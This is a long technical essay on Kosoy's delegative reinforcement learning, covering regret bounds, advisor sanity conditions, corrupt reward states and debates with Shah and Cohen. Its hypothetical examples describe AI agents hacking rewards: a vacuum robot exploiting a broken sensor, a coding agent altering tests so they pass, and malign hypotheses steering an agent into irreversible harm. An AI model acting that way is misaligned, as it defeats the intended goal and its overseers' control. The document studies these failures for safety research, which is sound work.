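Suppose an agent has 10 hypotheses and 4 actions, and its advisor takes a best action slightly more than 1% of the time (ε = 0.01). Let t̄ be 10, and set the unknown constant C to 1. Then Ξ is about 227, and Kosoy's formulas give the following values.

| Planning horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Bound on regret | Threshold η | Interval T | Expected delegations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
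| 2.6 × 10⁹ steps | 1 | 0.01 | 110 | 62,000 |
| 2.6 × 10¹³ steps | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,100 | 620,000 |
| 2.6 × 10¹⁷ steps | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 11,000 | 6.2 million |

Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for any horizon shorter than about 2.6 billion steps. It falls below 0.1 only beyond 2.6 × 10¹³ steps, which would take more than 800,000 years at one step per second. The last column doesn't involve C, but it is an average over the hypotheses and applies to the imaginary agent that never discards the true hypothesis.

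The required horizon is long mainly because the number of hypotheses enters the calculation to the sixth power. With two hypotheses instead of ten, the bound would reach 0.1 at a horizon of about 5 × 10⁸ steps. With an advisor who takes a best action 10% of the time instead of 1%, the original horizon would shorten only to about 3.5 × 10¹² steps. Part of the dependence on the number of hypotheses comes from requiring a guarantee for every hypothesis. Requiring only an average regret of 0.1 across the ten reduces the horizon to 2.6 × 10⁹ steps.

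These figures come from Kosoy's formula, an upper limit on regret that has to hold for even the worst worlds and advisors that meet her conditions. The agent's actual regret may be far lower. For the robot with the hesitant advisor and γ at 0.999, the formula gives about 1.5, which guarantees nothing, while the robot's actual regret is 0.047. The required horizon is also proportional to the fourth power of the unknown constant C, so every horizon in the table would be 10,000 times longer if C were 10 and 10,000 times shorter if it were 0.1. The paper reports no experiments that might show where typical cases fall.

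The theorem establishes that regret vanishes as the horizon grows, which the Heaven or Hell argument rules out for an agent on its own. Even with this guarantee, the agent may remove the true hypothesis and so lose its protection from traps. At the threshold in the table's middle row, the proof bounds the probability of this at 0.9% on average and 9% for any one true hypothesis.

### Finite models

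The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, acknowledged in its announcement of the result, *New paper* (2019), that such models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions. Kosoy simplifies deliberately. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, she explains that she starts with as many simplifying assumptions as she needs, as long as some of the core difficulty remains, and relaxes them once she has a solution.

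The theorem covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that with finitely many states and enough time, an agent can eventually ask about each one, whereas in reality it never meets exactly the same state twice. The number of states does not appear in Corollary 1, although they describe Kosoy's regret bound as growing linearly with it. If the other quantities are equal, the bound is the same for ten hypotheses about a million states as for ten hypotheses about three.

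This advantage is limited because an agent that knows little about a large world needs a great many hypotheses. Suppose a house has 20 rooms, each with two switches, one of which is fatal. If the rooms are independent, there are 2²⁰ possible arrangements, or about a million. With that many hypotheses and the other numbers unchanged, the bound falls below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 2 × 10⁴⁴ steps, even though a person could explain the house to the robot by pointing at 20 switches. Kosoy left bounds in terms of states and actions to future work.

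*Dimensional regret without resets* takes a step in that direction, with a regret bound that depends on a measure of dimension. Its assumption that the world has no traps is stricter than Kosoy's safety condition, since no step may lose any long-run value, even by bad luck. According to the post, carrying this assumption over to delegation would demand more of the advisor. The surgeon who takes the best available risk would no longer qualify, because that risk could still lose long-run value.

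A long list of hypotheses also creates a computational problem. Plaut and colleagues point out that updating the probabilities is intractable without strong assumptions, and that Kosoy assumes a finite list. With ten hypotheses the updating is easy. The algorithm also avoids the harder problem of finding the policy that does best on average across the hypotheses. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, Kosoy notes that in worlds with traps, even approximating this policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. This holds even when there are only a few hypotheses and all of them are deterministic. A delegating agent needs only the best policy for each hypothesis separately, and it leaves the decision to the advisor where the hypotheses disagree about what is safe.

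The requirement that the list include the truth is harder to meet. The same overview treats this as an open problem for learning agents in general, because the real world is usually too complicated to be among the hypotheses an agent can compute with. For a delegating agent, one of the hypotheses must also give the correct probability of every action the advisor might take in every state, and the advisor's behaviour must depend only on the current state. An advisor who gets tired, or who learns from watching the robot, violates this condition unless the state records those changes.

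The proof also relies on finiteness. A counterexample by Kosoy shows that a merely sane advisor is not enough in arbitrary environments. The agent has three actions, a, b and c ("commit"), and gets no reward until it first takes c. If it first takes c after τ steps, it can receive rewards for roughly the next τ steps and none after that. The share of those steps that give a reward equals the share of a's among the agent's earlier actions in one world, and the share of b's in the other.

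The advisor knows when to commit, but until then it picks a or b at random with equal probability. This meets the standard of sanity because the advisor makes the right choice half the time, and each wrong choice loses one step of reward on average, which is negligible over a long horizon. But the advisor behaves the same way in both worlds, and so does the environment until someone commits. The agent therefore learns nothing by asking, and what it learns after committing comes too late to use.

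Suppose the agent commits after 500 steps. It would earn about 500 by choosing correctly every time, but it earns about 250 by copying the advisor. It can't do better in both worlds, because every action a that helps in one is wasted in the other. The agent therefore loses half of what it could have earned, even though no single action was a serious mistake.

A fixed finite model excludes this case. The environment's state has to record how many times the agent has taken action a, and the best time to commit gets later as the horizon grows, so the count eventually exceeds what any fixed finite set of states can record. Kosoy expects the theory to extend to some infinite worlds and to some that the agent can observe only in part. She has considered requiring the advisor to avoid small losses far in the future, but worries that this would be too strict.

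### When the reward favours a hack

Suppose we give this agent a wrong reward. The robot again earns reward for dust entering its bin. In a house that is already clean, it can patrol the rooms for the little dust that has settled, or earn far more by tipping out its bin and collecting the dust again.

Since all the hypotheses share that reward, the agent can be unsure whether the sensor will register the same dust twice, which is a fact about the world, but not whether registered dust is the right thing to collect. Under the optimality condition, the best action in this house is therefore to tip out the bin.

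An owner who tips out the bin on one step in fifty, for whatever reason, meets the optimality condition, so Kosoy's theorem applies. It proves that this owner's robot, with a long enough horizon, will tip out its bin almost all the time.

A more typical owner never tips out the bin, so the theorem does not apply. The robot's behaviour then depends on its list of hypotheses.

If the designers have followed Kosoy's assumptions, the advisor is sane under every hypothesis. So under any hypothesis in which tipping yields the most reward, the advisor sometimes tips. If tipping yields the most reward under every hypothesis, it passes the test in step 2, and the robot tips out its bin without asking. The real owner would never have done this, but the robot never gives the owner a chance to show it.

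If the robot also considers a hypothesis in which the sensor ignores dust it has already counted and the owner, as advisor, never tips out the bin, it has to delegate whenever its policy selects tipping. The owner then goes on patrol instead. Suppose the two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the owner tips 1% of the time under the hypothesis that tipping pays. After about 690 of these delegations, the probability of that hypothesis falls below a threshold of 0.001, so the robot removes it and never tips out its bin. This is the outcome the owner wanted, but the robot reached it through a false belief about its sensor, which it will never test.

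The designers might instead include the true hypothesis, that tipping earns the most reward and the owner, as advisor, never does it. This breaks the theorem's assumptions. The algorithm also needs a small change, because step 1 requires a best policy made up of actions the advisor sometimes takes, and no such policy exists. Suppose the designers let the robot adopt any best policy. When that policy calls for tipping, the robot delegates, because the advisor never tips under the true hypothesis. The robot will not tip out its bin on its own as long as that hypothesis stays on the list.

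So the delegation rule can restrain the agent even where the theorem fails. But once the true hypothesis is the only one left, the robot has nothing more to learn from its owner and still has to ask every time its policy proposes tipping, so the argument that delegations become rare no longer holds. The robot's regret stays high forever under the specified reward, although it does about as well as its owner would under the intended reward. That may be satisfactory, but Kosoy's theorem does not prove it.

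Kosoy has suggested a weaker condition that would cover some of these cases. The advisor would only have to take a "good enough" action now and then, and the agent's regret would be measured against the best policy made up of good enough actions. If patrolling is good enough and tipping is not, the guarantee would favor patrolling well. But someone has to decide which actions are good enough, and if they use the specified reward to decide, tipping will qualify because it scores highest.

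Later work aims for guarantees about the agent's restraint itself. For example, the agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* is designed not to act on a wrong reward in situations its mentors would never enter. Kosoy had also worked out a version of her theory in which both the reward and the advice can become corrupt, but according to MIRI, she left it out of the 2019 paper to save space.

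## What the guarantee needs when reward and advice can be corrupted

Kosoy's 2019 theorem requires an advisor who sometimes takes the action that earns the most reward. It doesn't cover the owner who never tips out the bin, because tipping it out earns the most reward from the sensor. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar problem with Kosoy. He argued that an agent maximising a fixed reward function cannot learn that it should maximise a different one. Kosoy replied that an earlier version of her theory covers this case. In that version, the agent receives a reward signal but is uncertain where it can trust it.

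*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) describes corrupt states as those in which both the advisor and the reward signal stop being reliable. Each hypothesis now specifies how the world works, how the advisor behaves, and which states are uncorrupt (the set U). A hypothesis that classes a house with recycled dust in the bin as corrupt can also include an owner who never tips out the bin, because the advisor no longer has to do what the sensor rewards most. As in the corrupt reward MDP, the state has to record where the dust came from.

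### The locally sane advisor

Kosoy's conditions rank actions by how much they cost in the long run. Write x for 1−γ, which shrinks towards zero as the planning horizon grows. When x is small, the best score the agent can still get after taking action a in state s is a series in x:

Q(s, a) = Q⁰ + Q¹x + ½Q²x² + …

A⁰(s) is the set of actions with the highest Q⁰. A¹(s) contains the actions in A⁰(s) with the highest Q¹, and A²(s) contains those in A¹(s) with the highest Q². For the robot at its dock, going left scores 1−x, waiting one step scores 1−2x+x², and going right scores 0. So A⁰ contains going left and waiting, while A¹ contains only going left.

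An action outside A⁰ loses a fixed share of the reward the agent could have earned. Waiting, which is in A⁰ but not in A¹, loses one step's reward, however long the horizon is. The loss from an action in A¹ but not in A² shrinks to zero as the horizon grows.

An advisor is locally ε-sane if the agent starts in an uncorrupt state and four conditions hold in every uncorrupt state s. Here σ(a) is the probability that the advisor takes action a, and T(U | s, a) is the probability that the next state is uncorrupt.

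- **Containment:** the advisor never takes an action that might lead to a corrupt state. If σ(a) > 0, then T(U | s, a) = 1.
- **Safety:** the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value. If σ(a) > 0, then a is in A⁰(s).
- **Optimality:** the advisor takes some nearly optimal action often enough. Some a in A¹(s) has σ(a) > ε.
- **Sufficiency:** the agent can do nearly as well as possible without risking corruption. Some a in A²(s) has T(U | s, a) = 1.

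None of this restricts what the advisor does once the state is corrupt. For example, an owner whom the robot has manipulated into giving high ratings may give any advice.

The scores in these conditions must measure the intended reward. If they used an inflated sensor reading, the best plan would often be to enter a corrupt state, and Sufficiency would fail. With the intended reward, Sufficiency requires that the agent never needs a corrupt state to do its job well, which may be a serious restriction in practice. The advisor's probabilities may depend on the whole history, so an owner who gets tired after an hour can still qualify as an advisor if some hypothesis describes how the tiredness changes their choices.

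One more condition concerns the list of hypotheses as a whole. If two hypotheses both class the current state as uncorrupt, they must assign it the same reward. In symbols, if hypotheses j and k both place the state reached by history h among their uncorrupt states, then

r_j(h) = r_k(h).

The agent can therefore be unsure whether its display is broken, but it must know how to interpret a display that works. This condition would fail if the agent had two hypotheses in which the sensor worked but the owner valued a clean hall by different amounts. The agent would then have to learn from the advisor what the goal is, which is a different problem.

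Kosoy concedes that these requirements are unrealistic for human advisors, since they assume someone who can already avoid every catastrophe.

### Replacing corrupt states with a dead end

The algorithm needs only one change. In each hypothesis, the designers replace all the corrupt states with a single dead end that pays 0 and that no action can leave. Transitions between uncorrupt states keep their probabilities, and any probability of entering a corrupt state becomes a probability of entering the dead end:

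T′(dead end | s, a) = 1 − T(U | s, a).

The agent then runs the ordinary delegation algorithm on the modified hypotheses. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a permanent 0 is the worst possible future. The real corrupt state may be harmless or possible to leave, but the proof makes no assumptions about what the agent could still earn after entering it, because the advisor may be unreliable there too.

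This change turns corruption into a trap, which the existing theorem already covers. Kosoy's Corollary 2 states that, for every hypothesis k on a finite list that meets the conditions,

V*_k − V_k^π = O((1−γ)^(1/4)).

V*_k is the best attainable score if hypothesis k is true, and V_k^π is the delegating agent's score. Both scores are for the original world, with its corrupt states restored.

The proof first shows that an advisor who is locally sane in the original world is sane in the modified one. Sufficiency ensures that an agent can stay in U by taking actions in A². Each action may lose an amount of order x³, but over roughly 1/x steps the losses add up only to order x². Removing the corrupt states therefore barely changes the best attainable score, and the dead end leaves Q⁰ and Q¹ unchanged for the best plan. If Sufficiency required only an action in A¹, the accumulated loss could reach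 order x and change Q¹, on which the Optimality condition depends.

Containment ensures that the advisor's actions never lead to the dead end, so those actions' Q⁰ and Q¹ stay the same too. Actions that were safe or nearly optimal by the original scores therefore remain so. The starting condition keeps the agent from beginning in the dead end, where every policy would score 0. The agreement condition gives all the modified hypotheses the same reward function, as the theorem for sane advisors requires.

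To return to the original world, write W*_k and W_k^π for the best score and the agent's score in the modified world. Putting the corrupt states back cannot lower the agent's score, because the proof had counted everything after corruption as 0. So W_k^π ≤ V_k^π, and

V*_k − V_k^π ≤ (V*_k − W*_k) + (W*_k − W_k^π).

The first bracket is the loss from removing the corrupt states, which, by Sufficiency, is at most of order 1−γ. The second is the regret of a delegating agent with a sane advisor, which is at most of order (1−γ)^(1/4).

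### Does the result cover only ergodic environments?

Michael Cohen, who also studies agents that defer to an advisor, commented on Kosoy's post that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments. An environment is ergodic, or communicating, in this sense if the agent can get from any state to any other. If he were right, the result would not cover environments with traps and would be worth very little.

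As evidence, Cohen cited a line in the proof that sane advice carries over to the modified world. In that line, the proof assumes "without loss of generality" that the agent can reach every state from its starting state, and discards any it can't reach. Cohen pointed out that this might leave only one state.

That can happen only if the agent could never have left its starting state anyway. States that the agent cannot reach have no effect on what it observes or earns, so removing them does not change any policy's score. The condition also requires only that the agent can reach each state from the start, not that it can return. The robot vacuum cleaner can reach the foot of the stairs from its dock but cannot get back, so the house meets this condition even though it is not ergodic.

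If Cohen were right, the proof of Corollary 2 would fail. The proof applies the theorem for sane advisors to worlds with an inescapable dead end, and such worlds are not ergodic if the agent can reach the dead end. The theorem does not need ergodicity because the advisor knows which actions to avoid.

Cohen also questioned the post's introductory remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic learning. He had a point, because other standard bounds instead assume a world without traps, as Kosoy acknowledges in the 2019 abstract.

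### One display, two explanations

Suppose the robot can clean the hall, where its display reads 0.5, or take action c and drive behind the stove, where the display reads 1. It can drive back whenever it likes. There are two hypotheses:

- **H1:** heat has broken the sensor behind the stove, and the robot does nothing useful there.
- **H2:** the sensor works, and the robot does a better job behind the stove because there is more dust.

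The hall is uncorrupt under both hypotheses, and the space behind the stove is corrupt only under H1. The robot can't find out which hypothesis is true by going behind the stove, since the display will read 1 either way. Without an advisor, it would face the same difficulty as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

The owner's behaviour distinguishes the hypotheses. Under H1, whenever the robot is in the hall and asks, the owner keeps it there. Under H2, the owner instead steers it behind the stove with probability 0.05 and otherwise keeps it in the hall. Once the robot is behind the stove, the owner leaves it there.

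Both versions of the owner are locally sane for any ε below 0.05. Under H2, another step in the hall reduces the reward by half a unit, which is negligible in the long run, and the owner chooses the better action often enough. Under H1, cleaning the hall is the best the robot can do. The modified version of H1 puts a dead end behind the stove, so the robot plans as if driving there would end its rewards forever, although it could drive back.

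For a planning horizon of 100 million steps, Kosoy's 2017 settings give a removal threshold η of 0.01 and intervals of T = 100 steps. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to the two hypotheses. When it draws H1, it plans to stay in the hall. The owner might do that under either hypothesis, so the robot acts alone and learns nothing. When it draws H2, it plans to take c. The owner never does that under H1, so the robot delegates.

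If the owner takes c even once, the robot can rule out H1. Each time the owner stays in the hall instead, the odds on H2 are multiplied by 0.95. The robot removes H2 when its probability drops below 0.01, which means odds below 1 to 99. Since 0.95ⁿ first falls below 1/99 at n = 90, this takes 90 delegations without c, all of which the robot can complete within a single interval.

If H1 is true, the robot never goes behind the stove and loses no intended reward, because the owner's choices were also the best ones. If H2 is true, the owner takes c after about 20 delegations on average, and the robot then stays behind the stove. But there is a 1% chance that the owner will stay in the hall 90 times in a row. If that happens, the robot removes the true hypothesis and cleans the hall forever, earning half the reward it could have. The expected regret from this possibility is about 0.005.

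With a horizon 10,000 times longer, η falls to 0.001. The robot then needs 135 delegations without c before it removes H2, and the chance of removing it wrongly falls to about 0.1%. The threshold has to shrink as the horizon grows because, with a fixed threshold, the regret from this kind of mistake would remain however far ahead the robot planned.

This mistake makes the robot too cautious, but different bad luck could lead it to exploit the broken sensor. Suppose that under H1 the owner also wipes the sensor on 10% of delegations, which they never do under H2. If H1 is true, the chance that the owner only cleans the hall for 85 delegations in a row is about 1 in 7,750. If that happens, the robot removes H1, drives behind the stove and stays there, collecting a reward of 1 per step for doing nothing useful.

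Corollary 2 is weaker than MIRI's announcement, which states that, given certain assumptions, DRL ensures that an agent will "never" have its reward or advice channel corrupted. Under the corollary, the agent stays out of corrupt states as long as the true hypothesis remains on its list. As in the 2019 theorem, the chance that the agent removes this hypothesis vanishes in the long-horizon limit, but it is not zero for any particular agent. MIRI also states that the agent's own advisor cannot lead it into a corrupt state. Corollary 2 assumes this, as the Containment condition, rather than proving it.

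An agent that satisfies Corollary 2 will come close to the best attainable intended reward if its horizon is long enough, whichever hypothesis on its list is true. It may still exploit a corrupt reward occasionally. The result doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, because the published bound holds only up to an unknown constant that may depend on the whole list of hypotheses.

### Must the agent start with the right hypothesis?

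Shah accepted that an agent should stay out of some corrupt states, such as one where someone has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards. He suspected that the main difficulty was giving the agent the right hypotheses.

Suppose H1 is true, but the designers replace it on the robot's list with H3, under which the display is also correct and the owner takes c with probability 0.1. The robot then drives behind the stove on its first step without asking, just as it tipped out its bin when no hypothesis on its list gave it a reason to delegate.

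An almost correct hypothesis may not protect the robot either. Suppose H1 is true, and the owner steers the robot clockwise around the hall half the time and anticlockwise the other half. One hypothesis correctly describes the broken sensor and the owner's avoidance of the stove, but puts the chance of going clockwise at only 20%. The other has the equal split right, but gives the owner a 5% chance of taking c. On average, the error about direction counts more against the first hypothesis than the owner never taking c counts against the second. Although the direction doesn't matter, within a few dozen delegations the robot will usually remove the first hypothesis, the only one from which it could have learned to avoid the stove.

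In reply to Shah, Kosoy argued that the prior should ultimately be something like the universal prior, which covers every computable world and gives more probability to worlds with shorter descriptions. An agent with general intelligence would need such a prior, or an efficient substitute for it, to perform well. She therefore didn't think safety made the choice of prior much harder. Modelling the advisor would add little difficulty, because an agent intelligent enough to cause or prevent a global catastrophe has to model people anyway.

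Shah disagreed, though he said he had trouble articulating why. He expected many more hypotheses to lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both safe and capable. He also doubted that real systems would use an explicit prior or have an implicit one that looked anything like the universal prior.

Kosoy answered that it doesn't matter whether the prior is explicit. She defines an algorithm's prior, roughly, as the distribution over worlds for which one can prove the best bound on its average regret. A comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* makes the stronger claim that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average regret under some natural prior. According to the comment, this includes algorithms that use deep neural networks, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for them.

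Even if this is true, a system that performs well on average under some prior doesn't necessarily keep a list of hypotheses about its advisor or ask for help when they conflict. Designers would still have to build the delegation rule, which depends on knowing which actions the advisor would never take. In Kosoy's algorithm, "never" means a probability of exactly zero. A neural network that predicts the owner's choices will usually give every action a nonzero probability. If H1 gave c a probability of one in a billion, c would pass the test, and the robot could take it without asking. A designer could treat very small probabilities as zero, but the proof would need to account for the chance that the advisor takes such an action.

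Kosoy's argument is stronger on why the agent need not know which states are corrupt. The agent decides whether to delegate using only its hypotheses' predictions about the advisor. If one of the remaining hypotheses correctly predicts that the owner never drives behind the stove, the robot won't drive there alone, even if that hypothesis is wrong about the reason. So the agent needs a good model of the owner more than a theory of broken sensors, and a capable household robot might well learn to model its owner for other purposes.

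A guarantee for the simplicity prior is further off. Kosoy's Corollary 3 extends the 2017 result to a countably infinite list of hypotheses, which could in principle contain every computable world that meets her conditions. But it guarantees only that regret eventually vanishes for each hypothesis on the list, without giving a rate. An agent can achieve this by considering more of the list as its horizon grows. At any particular horizon, such an agent may not yet be considering the true hypothesis, so it may enter a corrupt state that it could have foreseen only by considering that hypothesis.

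Computing power is another obstacle. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the priors known to allow efficient, nearly optimal learning usually don't favour simple hypotheses and are too limited to describe the real world in much detail. Kosoy thinks it plausible that deep learning already learns according to a suitable prior, but says this idea needs a theory. She may be right that safety needs no special prior, but the prior she relies on does not yet exist in a form that we can both compute with and analyse.

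The same overview describes some ways to weaken the assumption that the list contains the true world. One is to prove regret bounds with an extra term that grows with the distance between the true world and the nearest hypothesis. Such a bound would protect the robot only if the distance measure treated a mistake about the stove as far more serious than a mistake about which way the owner walks around the hall.

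### Intentional hacking and malign hypotheses

Shah thought a capable AI system was more likely to cause a catastrophe on purpose, by working against people, than by accident. Kosoy replied that one can regard most intentional catastrophes as the result of ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward channel acts deliberately, but it doesn't know that the resulting state is corrupt. If it knew, it would expect no reward there.

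Hacking is a mistake for Kosoy's agent because its designers have replaced every corrupt state in its hypotheses with a dead end. An agent that maximises the number on its display could know that the sensor behind the stove is broken and drive there for that reason. It would have nothing left to learn from the owner about corruption. Kosoy's argument therefore shows how to design an agent for which hacking is a mistake, but it gives no reason to expect that an agent trained in some other way would treat hacking as a mistake.

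Her other example is a malign hypothesis in the agent's prior. A sufficiently rich prior may include worlds in which an intelligent being wants to manipulate the agent and controls what it observes. Such a hypothesis could predict everything correctly for years, until the agent faces an important decision, and then make false predictions that lead the agent to do something irreversible.

Suppose the robot has cleaned the hall for a year, and a malign hypothesis has matched the true one on every observation. According to the malign hypothesis, the owner will now switch off the smoke alarm, and doing so is best. Under the true hypothesis, the owner would never do this. If the robot draws the malign hypothesis and plans to switch off the alarm, it has to delegate to the owner. The owner leaves the alarm on, which is evidence against the malign hypothesis. If that hypothesis gave this choice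 zero probability, the robot can rule it out at once.

As with the stove, the robot asks because two hypotheses disagree, this time about what the owner might do. It doesn't need to recognise that anyone is trying to manipulate it. This is probably the approach's most attractive feature, since no one has to list the possible manipulations in advance. But it works only if, that morning, the robot is still considering the true hypothesis or another that predicts the same danger.

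A simplicity prior might lead the robot to discard the true hypothesis. In the usual version, each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its starting probability, so a malign hypothesis 7 bits shorter than the true one starts out 128 times as likely. With only these two on the list and a threshold of 0.01, the robot removes the true hypothesis after its first observation and then has no reason to ask its owner about the alarm. Kosoy acknowledges that a malign hypothesis might still succeed if it were overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. She suggests designing the prior to prevent this, for example by letting a world that contains the agent's own program have a short description. A lower threshold would also help, but the robot would ask its owner more questions.

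She also makes an exception for malign programs that arise inside the agent's computations and affect the world other than through the agent's chosen actions, for example by exploiting a hardware flaw. Such a program could do harm without the agent choosing an action, so the agent would have no decision to delegate.

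## Whether the agent must stay away from places where its reward could be exploited

Kosoy's agent avoids exploiting corrupt rewards by staying out of corrupt states. Shah and Kosoy discussed this in 2019 in the comments on the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, an issue in which Shah had summarised Kosoy's paper. His summary called both assumptions about the advisor unrealistic for a human, though he expected Kosoy to relax them. In the comments, he accepted that the agent might stay out of any area its advisor never explores, but it didn't feel like much progress to him if the guarantee required never exploring anywhere that reward hacking could occur.

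Kosoy confirmed that her algorithm works by never letting the agent enter a corrupt state, and she saw nothing wrong with that. She argued that an agent should not explore a state in which something has scrambled a person's brain so that they give high rewards. Shah agreed, and said that avoidance is obviously desirable for states that cause an existential catastrophe. Kosoy conceded that her model is extremely simplified, because real corruption comes in degrees and a real advisor avoids most of it but not all. Shah replied that this was closer to his objection but not quite it.

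He also worried about harmful plans that an advisor would fail to recognise. Suppose an AI system that wants to make paperclips builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise the gadget is a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy answered that an advisor would not build something they did not understand, so the agent could not build it either. To make this less restrictive, she imagined the advisor writing down their reasoning in a diary before acting on any complicated plan. The agent would have to do the same, in terms the advisor could follow and might have written. She admitted that this isn't a sufficient defence against manipulation, since the agent could write down every argument for a plan and none against it.

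Shah then asked whether delegation makes an agent any safer than having a person review all its actions, or only reduces the work of reviewing. Kosoy said that the current version more or less just reduces that work, though it is conservative. A reviewer might approve the gadget because it looks harmless, whereas a delegating agent may take only actions that the advisor might have taken. Delegation could reduce the reviewing work greatly. In the earlier example with ten hypotheses and a horizon of 2.6 × 10¹³ steps, the bound allowed 620,000 delegations, or about one for every 42 million steps.

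### The case for staying out

Shah's phrase "anywhere that reward hacking could occur" covers more than Kosoy's corrupt states. The robot vacuum cleaner can drive from the hall to the broken sensor behind the stove at any time, so reward hacking could occur at any moment. But the hall itself is not corrupt, so the robot may work there all day. Kosoy's guarantee allows an agent to work near an exploit as long as the agent doesn't use it.

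Kosoy did not set out her case for avoiding corrupt states step by step, but it seems to rest on three claims:

1. Nothing that the agent observes in a corrupt state reveals the intended reward there.
2. A visit to a corrupt state therefore teaches the agent nothing about the intended reward.
3. The agent can obtain nearly all the intended value without entering a corrupt state.

If these claims are true, an agent that stays out of such places gives up no useful information and almost no value. The claims are clearly true of the scrambled brain, since that person's ratings carry no information and no reasonable task requires them, but other cases are harder to judge.

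### What a visit can teach

In a corrupt state, the reward and the advice are unreliable, but the agent's other observations may be fine. The robot behind the stove might have a working thermometer. If the thermometer reads 90°C, and the robot knows that such heat breaks its dust sensor, it has learned to ignore the display. Even if the robot learns nothing while it is there, it may learn something after it leaves. Suppose it spends an hour behind the stove, then returns to the hall, where its sensor works, and finds dust still drifting out. It now has evidence that it wasn't cleaning.

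Kosoy's algorithm cannot use such evidence, because the designers have replaced every corrupt state in its hypotheses with a dead end. H1 is the hypothesis that heat has broken the sensor. In its modified version, driving behind the stove leads to a special "dead end" observation that never occurs in reality. If the robot does end up there, it sees an ordinary wall and a display that reads 1. This observation has zero probability under the modified H1, so Bayes' rule eliminates H1 even though it is true. The robot then concludes that its sensor works, and it stays behind the stove. An agent of this kind therefore has to avoid corrupt states.

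The claim that corrupt states reveal nothing is also false if they are only partly corrupt. Suppose heat behind the stove adds 0.3 to every reading, so two spots there with true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 show as 0.7 and 0.9. The hall is worth 0.5. A robot that knows that heat adds between 0.25 and 0.35 can work out that the better spot is worth between 0.55 and 0.65, so it should clean there instead of in the hall.

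Kosoy's model handles this case badly. If the designers class both spots as corrupt, the robot loses a tenth of a unit of reward at every step. They could instead class the spots as uncorrupt and subtract 0.3 from the display. But the agreement condition requires every hypothesis that classes the spots as uncorrupt to subtract the same amount, so the designers would have to know the exact error before the robot started.

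Corrupted rewards can also help an agent locate the corruption, as with the "spiky" corruption that Mancuso and colleagues studied. The agent can learn from a spike that a reading is suspect, but not what the reading should have been. An ordinary learner has to visit the state to observe the spike. The visit is acceptable behind a stove but not in the case of the scrambled brain. Everitt and colleagues consider giving the agent richer data than its own rewards, which would also weaken the claim that the agent learns nothing from visits.

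So the argument from information is strong where corruption affects everything the agent can observe, or where the agent cannot undo it. If the fault is mild and reversible, a short visit may be the most efficient way to learn, and a rule against it would make learning harder.

### How much value lies outside

Sufficiency, the fourth condition in Kosoy's definition of a locally sane advisor, corresponds to the claim that nearly all the value lies outside the corrupt states, but it is much stricter. It requires that in every uncorrupt state, some action in A² is certain to keep the agent in uncorrupt states.

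Suppose the robot can reach the bedroom in two steps through a sunlit passage, where glare corrupts its sensor, or in three steps by another route. It earns 1 for each step in the bedroom, so the passage gives a score of γ² and the longer route γ³. The longer route delays the robot by one step however long the horizon is, so it isn't in A¹, let alone A², and Sufficiency fails. This happens even though the scores differ by only about 0.001 with a horizon of 1,000 steps, which most people would consider almost no loss. No advisor can meet the conditions here, because Optimality requires the advisor to use the passage sometimes and Containment forbids it.

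The proof doesn't need a condition this strict. Designers could apply Kosoy's theorem for sane advisors directly to the modified world, where the passage is a dead end, and require the advisor to be sane there. The theorem then guarantees that the agent does nearly as well, in the long run, as the best policy that stays out of corrupt states, even if those states are worth a great deal. The amount of value outside them determines the agent's usefulness but doesn't affect its safety.

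The designers' choice of which states to call corrupt matters a great deal, as the example of a coding agent shows. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a date-handling module. The specified reward is 1 if all 200 tests pass, while the intended reward is for correct code. One test checks for a date format the company no longer uses, so a good repair has to change that test.

If the designers class every state in which the agent has edited a test as corrupt, the agent cannot finish the job, and all the intended value lies in states it must avoid. They could instead forbid only states where all the tests pass but the code is wrong, which the agent never needs to enter. But Sufficiency and Containment both require certainty, and programmers can rarely be certain. If even the most careful edit has one chance in a thousand of introducing an error that the tests miss, the agent can be certain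 of avoiding corruption only by leaving the code alone. Kosoy has also worked on versions of the theory that tolerate a small chance of corruption when the advisor acts.

A state near the tests can still be informative after the agent has changed something there. If the agent has edited one of 200 tests, the other 199 still show whether its code works. A rule that kept agents away from checkers would also have prevented one agent in *OWE-Bench* from taking measurements with an edited copy of one.

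Delegation could help here by letting an engineer act when the agent's plan involves changing a test. The engineer would correct an outdated test but leave alone a test that fails because the code is wrong. To learn from this, the agent needs hypotheses that distinguish the two situations. If its hypotheses cover only whether engineers edit tests at all, the agent would conclude from one legitimate edit that any edit is allowed.

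### When nobody knows the border

Although the agent need not know where the corrupt states begin, its advisor has to, at least well enough to avoid them.

Suppose a kitchen floor has 100 tiles. Heat corrupts the robot's sensor on five of them, and the robot cannot clean properly there. The owner knows only that these five are among the 20 tiles nearest the stove. If the owner sometimes sends the robot onto those 20, the robot will eventually reach a corrupt one, which violates Containment. It will then take the owner's choice as evidence that the tile is fine.

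When people know less about where a reward goes wrong, they have to forbid more useful work. If the owner avoids all 20 tiles, the robot misses 15 of the 95 tiles it could usefully clean. If dust settles evenly, it loses about 16% of the intended reward. The designers can still obtain the weaker guarantee by treating all 20 tiles as a dead end, but this only ensures that the robot will do nearly as well as the best policy that avoids those tiles.

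This seems the best version of Shah's complaint. When the danger is a scrambled brain, a wide margin excludes nothing that anyone wants. But much of the useful work of a household robot or a coding agent may lie within the margin, so better information about the border would be valuable.

### Corrupt places and unfamiliar places

Shah described the agent as staying out of any area the advisor never explores. The actual rule is less strict. It lets the agent act alone in a place the advisor has never been if the agent's remaining hypotheses agree that the advisor might take the same action there.

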